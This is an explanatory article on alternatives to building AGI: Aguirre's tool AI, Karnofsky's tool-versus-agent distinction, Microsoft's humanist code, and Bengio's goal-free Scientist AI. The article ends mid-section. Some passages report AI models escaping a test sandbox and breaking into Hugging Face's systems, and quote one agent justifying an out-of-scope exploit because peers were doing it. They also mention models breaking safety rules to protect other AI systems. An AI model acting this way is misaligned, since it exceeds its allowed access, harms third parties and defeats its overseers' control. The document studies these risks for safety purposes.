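# Narrow, tool-like, bounded and staged paths to transformative AI

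## The options between building AGI and building no advanced AI

Narrow, tool-like, bounded and staged paths to transformative AI are proposals for getting much of what people hope for from advanced AI without building, or before building, a general machine that acts on its own. Their supporters reject both of the better-known positions, that companies and states should build such a machine as fast as they can and that everyone should stop developing advanced AI. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

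### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work and can act on its own. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

Other sources set these thresholds differently, so an announcement that AGI has arrived can mean different things. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). *From AGI to ASI*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a lower threshold for AGI, which only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its threshold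 for superintelligence is far higher, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

"Transformative" describes an effect on society, while "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do, so transformative AI does not logically require AGI. Looms, pumps and engines drove the industrial revolution, though each could do only a few kinds of work.

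Genewein and colleagues argue that falling costs would turn today's most expensive AI work into a commodity even if the best models never improved again. They estimate that hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper per unit of computation each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation a fixed task needs by about a factor of three. Together, these make the task 4.5 times cheaper each year, which they round down to 4. A job that costs $1 billion in computation today would then cost 1 billion ÷ 4⁶, or about $244,000, in six years, and a little under $1,000 in ten. Today's most expensive AI runs include drafting patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, and at those prices almost anyone could order such work. The researchers concede that their estimates could be off by orders of magnitude, and that any work that still needs a person would become the bottleneck.

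If this argument is even roughly right, society can change enormously without AGI, but it doesn't follow that narrow systems would be enough. The argument is about today's AI becoming cheap, and today's AI is already very general and often works as an agent, meaning a system that pursues an outcome over many steps and chooses its own actions. How much of the benefit would remain without those features is disputed.

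### Autonomy, generality, capability and pace

Most of the proposals limit a system's autonomy, generality or capability, or some combination of these. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each step. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can do or learn to do. Capability is how well it does those tasks compared with skilled people. Developers can limit autonomy by withholding tools or requiring approval for every action, generality by training on data from one domain, and capability by training with less computation. Real systems exist for all eight combinations of high and low autonomy, generality and capability.

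| Autonomy | Generality | Capability | A real system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | The spelling checker in Microsoft Word |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Low | High | Low | GPT-3 (2020), which continued any text, often wrongly |
| High | Low | Low | The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner |
| Low | High | High | OpenAI's o1-preview (2024), which answered doctoral-level science questions in a chat window, without web access |
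| High | Low | High | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| High | High | Low | AutoGPT (2023), which ran GPT-4 in a loop towards a user's goal and usually got stuck |
| High | High | High | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

The "high" and "low" ratings are rough and go out of date. For example, o1-preview would look weak next to the models of late 2026. The last row is the one that worries people. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 to work directly inside software instead of advising a person what to click. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks systems that combine all three properties should not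 be built.

The properties are harder to separate in practice than in a table. For example, AutoGPT turned a chat model into an agent, though a poor one, without retraining it. AutoGPT was a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools.

The pace of development is a fourth thing to limit. Unlike the other three, it is a property of a company or an industry rather than of a system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its models escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for deployment. In August it found early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking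 and restricted it further. Over the following week, the computation used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of that computation went to other models instead, so the total amount of reinforcement learning was almost unchanged.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki also asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

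### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Much of the older literature sorts AI systems into four types that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-range goals in the world without waiting for commands. A tool is software that does what its user directs and has no goals of its own.

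Bostrom was writing about superintelligent systems, so all four types are general and extremely capable, and they differ mainly in autonomy. His "tool" is therefore a narrower category than "tool AI" in current debates, which means AI that people keep under their direction by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability so that all three are never high at once. Recent proposals mostly use the term "predictors" for oracles, meaning systems that assign probabilities to statements and take no actions. A 2026 coding agent is closest to a genie, since it accepts an instruction, works on it for some hours and reports back.

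### The risks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. People may use AI to do harm, AI systems may pursue goals that nobody intended, or harm may build up from the way AI becomes part of the economy and politics. Debates about the intermediate paths concern six risks, two of which the restrictions themselves can cause.

- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.
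- Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid.
- Concentration of power means that AI lets one company, government or small group dominate everyone else.
- Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, with no takeover.
- War between states could grow out of a race to build AI, or out of one state's attempt to stop another's project by force.
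- Benefits forgone or delayed are the cures, discoveries and income that people miss because a restriction held back the AI that would have produced them.

A limit that reduces one of these risks may do nothing about another. A narrow model that designs proteins is unlikely to escape human control, but someone could still use it to design a toxin.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best-known measurements of AI agents come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to agents and to skilled professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the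 time an agent can work alone, because it measures how hard a task is and the tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results on a wider set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year.

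*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, that is a little over four months of progress, so it hardly matters for deciding where to set a limit.

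More importantly, the tasks leave out work that calls for judgment. METR also tried models on such work by asking them to design new tests of AI, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

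*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI does inside companies. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that, on 1 September, the best models should manage 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's internal data give a figure 133 times shorter, about twelve minutes. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, since the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general capabilities index, not measured by METR. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with what OpenAI says about its researchers. OpenAI reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to step in at least once.

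General models already work as agents on tasks of a day or more when someone can specify the task and check the result, but they are much less dependable otherwise.

They may also be improving faster than before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's investigation at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It reports that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation of research is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

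Cotra estimates how much faster research labour would have to become for the pace of capabilities progress to double. Capabilities grow with both computation and better methods, so if methods alone account for the speed-up, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times because ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. The figure depends heavily on the simple model behind it. But for plans that rely on stopping at some future level of capability, even a much smaller speed-up leaves less time to agree on the stop.

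OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has already reached AGI, though Fried notes that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Given its results on judgment and on Epoch's tasks, Astra does not qualify if AGI has to match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. But it is close enough to change what the proposals would require. A ban on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability would force companies to withdraw or rebuild products they now sell, unless the threshold were very high. A ban on superintelligence, or a ceiling somewhat above the present level, would require them to stop at a point they have not yet reached.

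The proposals fall into five families. Aguirre advocates narrow and tool AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants predictors without goals, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued for networks of specialised services. Jessica Taylor and Michael Cohen, both AI safety researchers, have designed bounded systems. Taylor's optimise less hard, and Cohen's limit their planning to a closed episode. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, supports staged development, and Pachocki has similarly called for a slower pace.

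| Family | What it limits | What it still permits | Who proposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AI and tool AI | At least one of autonomy, generality and capability | Superhuman systems in one domain; general assistants under close human direction | Aguirre |
| Predictors without goals | Goals and actions | Highly capable answers and forecasts on any subject | Bengio |
| Specialised services | The scope of each single system | Nearly every task, across the network as a whole | Drexler |
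| Bounded general systems | Knowledge, planning horizon, optimisation or permitted actions | General systems, including agents, inside the bounds | Taylor; Cohen |
| Staged development | Pace, and the highest capability allowed at each stage | More capable general AI, once developers meet the conditions for the next stage | Miotti; Pachocki, on pace |

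## Keeping AI narrow or under direct human direction

People who favour tool AI want machines to do much of the calculating and searching while people keep making the decisions. They disagree about whether a tool may be general. Some would allow a system that can answer questions on any subject, as long as it does nothing else, and others would rather confine each system to one field.

### Showing options without acting on them

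Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool-like AI in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to design a "Friendly" AGI, a machine far more intelligent than people that would reshape the world according to carefully chosen goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because it would rely on an untested theory. He also complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would pursue goals of its own, when almost no existing software did.

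His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting the driver to follow the route, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. A programmer who can write the calculation as a separate step can follow it with either of these. Karnofsky accepted that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool version, but it seemed to him that most of those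 would also rule out the institute's plan of choosing the machine's goals by hand.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which other writers at the time pictured as agents locked in a box or agents whose goal was to answer questions. A tool in his sense has no goal, though it can misread a question and rank the wrong answer first.

Karnofsky had already heard three objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that a program might need to act in order to collect data. He answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed and report what further data would help, and that people could relax this rule gradually as they gained experience. The third was that people racing for power would build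 agents anyway. He granted that they might, but thought the remedy was security against reckless programmers, who would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory.

Karnofsky suspected that intelligence involves separate steps of listing actions and scoring them, which a program could then display. A large language model has no such list to display, and its explanation of an answer is more generated text, which may not match how it reached the answer. But a developer can still choose whether to send a model's output to a screen or to a program that executes it, and most later versions of tool AI depend on that choice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, traces the idea of tool AI to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, and argues that tools tend to turn into agents.

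### Aguirre's three properties

Karnofsky's tool could be fully general and superhuman, since he restricted only what happens to its answers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also restricts the system itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high "intelligence" (his word for capability). People are effective because they combine all three. A machine that does so can replace a person outright, and at a superhuman level it could replace a company or a government.

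Systems with only one of the properties worry him least. His examples in the chapter *Engineering the future* are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Systems with two properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He thinks full AGI and superintelligence, which have all three, must wait. He doesn't think being a tool makes a system safe, and compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

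Aguirre defines a "strong" degree of each property as follows.

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones.
- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

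He then proposes rules that tighten with each added property.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; regulators may have to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe |
| Two | The developer registers with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
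| All three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Any model above a compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

Liability law would also give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would pay for any harm the systems did, even if no one had been careless. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability, under which the victim usually has to prove fault.

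The compute cap is the only rule that bans anything. Aguirre argues for blocking what he calls full AGI, which does essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as top experts. But a somewhat weaker system could still be strong in all three properties, and the draft rules would permit it if its developer met the conditions.

### Three systems under the test

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, is easy to classify. It takes a sequence of amino acids, returns a three-dimensional shape and stops. It can't write a letter or learn to. Aguirre counts it as strong in intelligence and nothing else, because it is extremely good at its one job. Under his proposal, its developer would need no permission to train it. By his figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so it also falls far below any likely cap on computation.

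"Narrow" is a loose term. Aguirre's definition covers AI trained for one task or a "family of tasks", but he doesn't say how big a family can be. A model that predicted protein shapes, designed drugs and planned the experiments to test them would still work only in biology. He also expects that developers with a limited computing budget might spend half of it on general training and half on one field. That could produce a system with superhuman skill in the field and near-human general ability, so its abilities would be broad even though its purpose was narrow.

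A chat assistant is harder to classify because it is unclear whether it counts as autonomous. Aguirre rates the original GPT-4 as strong in generality only. An assistant built on one of the best models of late 2026 is also strong in intelligence, at least in mathematics, science and programming. If we judge it by its chat window, where it replies and then waits, it has only those two properties. But the definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could "easily" make autonomous, and a programmer can put the same model in a scaffold with little effort. On that reading, the assistant has all three properties. Aguirre presumably rates GPT-4 as not autonomous because early scaffolds such as AutoGPT worked so badly.

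So the rating depends on who might modify the system. The developer can change it substantially, as can anyone who has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but someone who can only type into a website can't do much to it. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. If neither works, almost no systems will be general, highly capable and dependably passive, and tool AI will be limited to narrow systems and weaker general ones.

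Keeping a system passive may also hold back its abilities. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that agency is a core part of how AI becomes more intelligent, because systems that act can learn from the results. It cites game-playing, piloting vehicles and writing programs as areas where this worked. A developer could train a model by letting it act and then sell a version that only answers questions, but the model would keep the skills it learned by acting, and someone could put them back to use.

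A late-2026 coding agent probably has all three properties, though its developer could dispute each of them. On autonomy, it carries out many-step tasks that would take a person days, but OpenAI's figures showed that people often have to step in along the way, and Aguirre doesn't specify how much oversight is "significant". Its generality could also be disputed, because coding sounds like a single trade. But according to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), some technology commentators announced AGI in late 2025 after Anthropic improved its coding agent, Claude Code, which they saw as a general system that could do almost any work done on a computer. As for intelligence, the best agents solve research-level mathematics but fall short of the judgment that Epoch AI expects of its staff.

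If a regulator decided that the agent was strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training it. If the developer convinced the regulator that the agent was not strong in one of them, registration would be enough. A good deal of money would therefore depend on how the regulator interpreted words like "easily", "significant" and "broad".

### What counts as human control

Aguirre sets two conditions for calling a system controllable. First, people must be centrally involved in what it does and must not hand over the key decisions. Second, to the extent that the system acts on its own, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

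In early 2025, Aguirre wrote that most AI already left the key decisions to people. In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he described the systems of the time as things that mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". That is less true now, because companies sell agents that work for hours or days on one instruction.

Developers will find it difficult to supply the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields publish expected accident rates and mean times between failures, but testing alone gives rather weak figures for AI agents. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure. Testers can then be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, it could still have 300 serious failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million tasks in a row without a serious failure, and those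 tasks would have to resemble the real ones. This is one reason to want formal proofs of properties such as "a person can shut this program down". Aguirre hopes AI will help write these proofs.

He would also let engineers combine limited parts into a larger system whose workings people can follow. Some of the parts could be opaque, but none would come close to AGI.

### Preferring a narrow tool where one will do

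Human direction of AI does little good if people can't tell whether the AI's advice is sound. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that people can judge this far more easily for narrow tools than for general ones.

To build a program that judges whether two photographs show the same face, for example, developers have to define the task and collect examples with known answers. They can use such examples to measure the error rate, both overall and by ethnicity, sex or age. Because the task is the same, what one police force learns about the program is useful to the next. An officer who receives a match doesn't have to redo the comparison, but does have to weigh it against information the program didn't have and take responsibility for the decision. Relins and Birks don't claim that this makes narrow AI safe, and they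 point to its bad record in criminal justice. They argue that people were able to find and measure the faults.

A general model that summarises a case file is much harder to check. Many different summaries could be acceptable, and a summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. To find the mistakes, a reviewer has to know or work out the correct analysis, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a more dramatic version of the problem, arguing that driving directions are harmless but that people who follow big, complicated plans they don't really understand could carry out a takeover without knowing it.

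This is a difficulty for Aguirre's proposal to allow fairly capable general assistants as long as people keep the key decisions, because people may keep those decisions in name only. But Relins and Birks go too far if they mean their argument to cover all general AI, because checking work often takes much less effort than doing it. A mathematician can run a long proof through a proof checker, and a chemist can test a suggested catalyst without knowing how the model came up with it. Relins and Birks's argument works best for reports, assessments and summaries, which make up a lot of office work. It sometimes applies even where automatic checks exist. They cite a 2025 finding by Rein that code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

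Relins and Birks derive a rule of parsimony from this. An agency should prefer a narrow tool if one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. They accept that in many cases no such tool will be available. The agency should then record why it needs a general model, so that it doesn't choose one merely for convenience.

A company can put a general model behind an interface that does only one thing, such as drafting witness statements, and sell it as a narrow product. Relins and Birks would still class the product as general, because it keeps the model's faults. They apply this even to a long chain of programs in which a general model performs a single step. By that standard, many products now sold as specialised AI are not narrow.

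### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* extremely capable systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one domain and with limited autonomy. Medicine was a leading example. Microsoft's best-known specialised system, MAI-DxO, had diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases correctly, compared with about 20% for doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books. But MAI-DxO is a scaffold around general language models. It is narrow because of what Microsoft uses it for, and someone could use the models inside it for something else.

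While Suleyman's essay is about what to build, the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 covers how its models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task they can't complete within the rules rather than look for a way around them. OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox that summer, which a model that reliably followed these rules would not have done.

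It is hard to know how reliably any model would obey. When the draft was published, Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model trained on the code would not come with the failure probability that Aguirre wants. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an interview about his later essay series, he argues for guardrails outside the model, limits on who has access to it, and liability. These measures would still do some good if the training failed.

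Microsoft's approach has the practical advantage that the company can adopt it alone, whereas Aguirre's eventually needs an international agreement and a new regulator.

### Tools now, AGI perhaps later

Aguirre asks people to postpone AGI, not to give it up for good. He thinks they would lose surprisingly little by relying on tools in the meantime, because the world already has physicists, biologists and doctors who could do much more with better tools. He admits that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people who wait can still build AGI later if it turns out to be both safe and necessary, and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas people who rush and lose control may not get another chance.

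The strength of this argument depends on how much waiting reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose the probability of disaster is p if AGI is built now and q if it is built later, and that the delay forfeits a share c of the benefits. If a disaster leaves nothing of value, waiting is better when (1 − q)(1 − c) is greater than 1 − p. With p at 10% and q at 5%, waiting is better as long as c is below about 5%. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. On these numbers, someone who cares only about people alive today, and who believes AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, should accept a delay of up to about seven years. Someone who gives equal weight to the many generations still to come should accept a far longer delay. But if q is no lower than p, because safety research stalls or a less careful group builds AGI in the meantime, waiting forfeits benefits without reducing the risk.

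Aguirre responds to the worry about rivals by arguing that a race between the United States and China would only decide which country is taken over by superintelligence first, because he thinks superintelligence would absorb a country's power rather than add to it. This argument gives governments a reason to hold back if they believe it, but a government that expects to keep control of its AGI will not. Instead of a race, Aguirre would have the US government fund an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI.

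In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios running to 2035. One explores what a world of Tool AI might look like in practice, meaning advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgment. The other describes decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts, and revised them through several rounds of comments. The 13 named contributors to the Tool AI scenario include the economist Anton Korinek, researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Aguirre.

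The scenario assumes that many of the benefits people expect from AGI could come from tool-like systems, and explores what would follow if developers scaled up tools instead of agents. It therefore isn't evidence for that assumption. Its authors offer it as something concrete to criticise, not as a prediction or an endorsement. Poverty persists in the imagined world, and one response is a set of national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. Another tension is between safety and speed, which Erkers discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025).

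According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". In a comment on the Foresight Institute's launch post, the researcher David Denkenberger contrasted this with two surveys he had run on forums where people discuss AI risk. A ban on AI agents had little support on LessWrong and received one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Denkenberger noted that his question implied a permanent ban, and that a temporary one might have done better. One of the scenario's authors agreed that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, which would keep the option of AGI open while society got used to the tools and prepared for something stronger. The author suspected that the experts might have reacted very differently to a future "locked in forever".

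The two results are compatible, since someone can prefer a world of tools for the next decade without wanting to outlaw agents. Neither is strong evidence of expert opinion in general, because the Foresight interviewees were people willing to help with a project about alternatives to AGI, and the forum respondents were volunteers. Some people outside these groups are also sympathetic to the idea. Nature's *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026) calls for "pro-worker" AI tools that amplify human expertise, instead of a race to replace people.

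## Predictors without goals: Bengio's Scientist AI

A company can limit a model to a chat window and still not know whether training has given it goals. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a very capable system that has no goals, which he calls Scientist AI. Its core would only estimate the probability that a statement is true, whatever the subject. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

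The proposal depends on an AI being able to understand the world without wanting anything. A weather model can forecast a hurricane without preferring that it hit or miss a city. Bengio thinks a system can also forecast what people will do, or what will happen if an AI agent takes some action, without preferring any particular outcome.

### From boxed oracles to training without preferences

The idea of a machine that only answers questions is much older. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took a superintelligence as given and examined how people might control it by confining it and using it only as an oracle that answers questions. This is hard because answers can affect the world. An oracle with a goal could pick answers that lead its users to serve that goal. Even the goal of being accurate could be dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues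 point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a system that maximises its accuracy over the long run has a reason to make the world more predictable.

In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed removing an oracle's incentive to influence its readers by scoring it only when its answer was erased unread. Bengio and his colleagues borrow from this idea, but they mainly want to train the system so that it never develops preferences. If that works, there is much less risk to contain by confining the system.

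According to the 2025 paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", or ways to act on the world. Bengio and colleagues leave intelligence and generality unlimited and remove the goals. As a second safeguard, they restrict the system's affordances to giving probabilities.

They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no preference if its trainers score it only on the probability it gives to the correct label. If the trainers count mistakes about dogs twice, the program has a small preference.

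Bengio believes that today's models pick up goals in two ways. Pre-training teaches them to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results or approval. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitation could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, which does nothing for the user's goal. They also quote an agent involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It noted that the exploit was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." That reads a lot like a person making excuses, but the agent had been through both kinds of training, so the quote doesn't show whether imitation or reward caused this.

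### From raw text to a guarded answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design, which starts with the training data. Developers rewrite every record as either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a program's output, or a "communication act", a statement that somebody said something. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The new sentence is true even though the claim it reports is false. Most of the internet would be recorded as communication acts, and a model could learn from them by explaining why people wrote what they wrote, without learning to write like them.

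The predictor then estimates how likely the claims themselves are to be true. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ. The prior, P₀, gives each possible explanation of the world a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to state it. The posterior reweights these explanations by how well they account for the data set Dₙ.

Lu and Bengio give the example of a company that says its product is safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the product had an 80% chance of being safe before anyone made a statement about it. If the company would say "safe" 99% of the time when that is true and 90% when it isn't, its statement raises the probability only to about 81%. If an independent laboratory would say "safe" 95% of the time when that is true and 10% when it isn't, its statement alone would raise the probability from 80% to about 97%. A model that imitates text learns mainly that companies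 call their products safe.

A second model, the explainer, proposes "latent" statements, such as "The company hid a failed test", which nobody has observed but which would account for the data. Whenever a record reports a claim, the explainer has to include the claim itself among the candidates, so the predictor is trained to judge "X is true" even in fields where almost all the data has the form "someone said X". The predictor assigns probabilities to the latent statements, and the system can average over several sets of them to improve its answer. A user can also read the statements as an explanation, much as a proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture.

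Finally, ordinary code (the scaffold) decides whether to release the answer. People specify a harmful event H, and the scaffold asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of H compared with staying silent:

Δ = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

Here Q is the predictor's estimate, logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), and a negative Δ counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. If releasing an answer raised the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, Δ would be about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. A rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million gives almost the same Δ, so the same threshold would also block an answer that doubled the risk of a rare disaster.

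The guardrail still needs a definition of H, and Bengio and colleagues concede that one able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because the guardrail uses it as a filter and nothing is trained to pursue it.

### Consequence-invariant training

Rewriting the data is supposed to stop the predictor from imitating human goals. A separate rule, meant to stop training from rewarding goals, requires training to be "consequence-invariant", which means it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what would happen when people use its answers. The rule covers the training objective, model updates and the choice of which saved version to keep.

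| Training method | Does the design allow it? |
| --- | --- |
| Learning to predict a fixed set of rewritten records | Yes |
| Learning to predict the effects of actions, including its own answers | Yes, if those effects never become a reward |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly | No |
| Reinforcement learning on whether actions achieved a goal in the world | No |
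| Keeping whichever version performed best after release | No |
| Adding what happened after release to the data for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary records |
| Ordinary pre-training on human text | No, because the text has not been rewritten |

This rules out much of how companies make chat assistants and agents today. Ordinary pre-training follows the consequence rule, since it also works from fixed data, but it doesn't meet the requirement to rewrite the data. So developers could not start from an existing language model and still rely on the full safety argument.

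Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. For every way of swapping future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. This blocks some kinds of steering but permits others. In their example, a number moves left or right at random along a line, and published forecasts can influence which way it goes. A predictor that satisfied the rule could not steer the number to +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour steers it to −5, but it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The rule also has no effect on anything the past already determines. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the mathematical rule and the informal one to future work.

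### The safety bound

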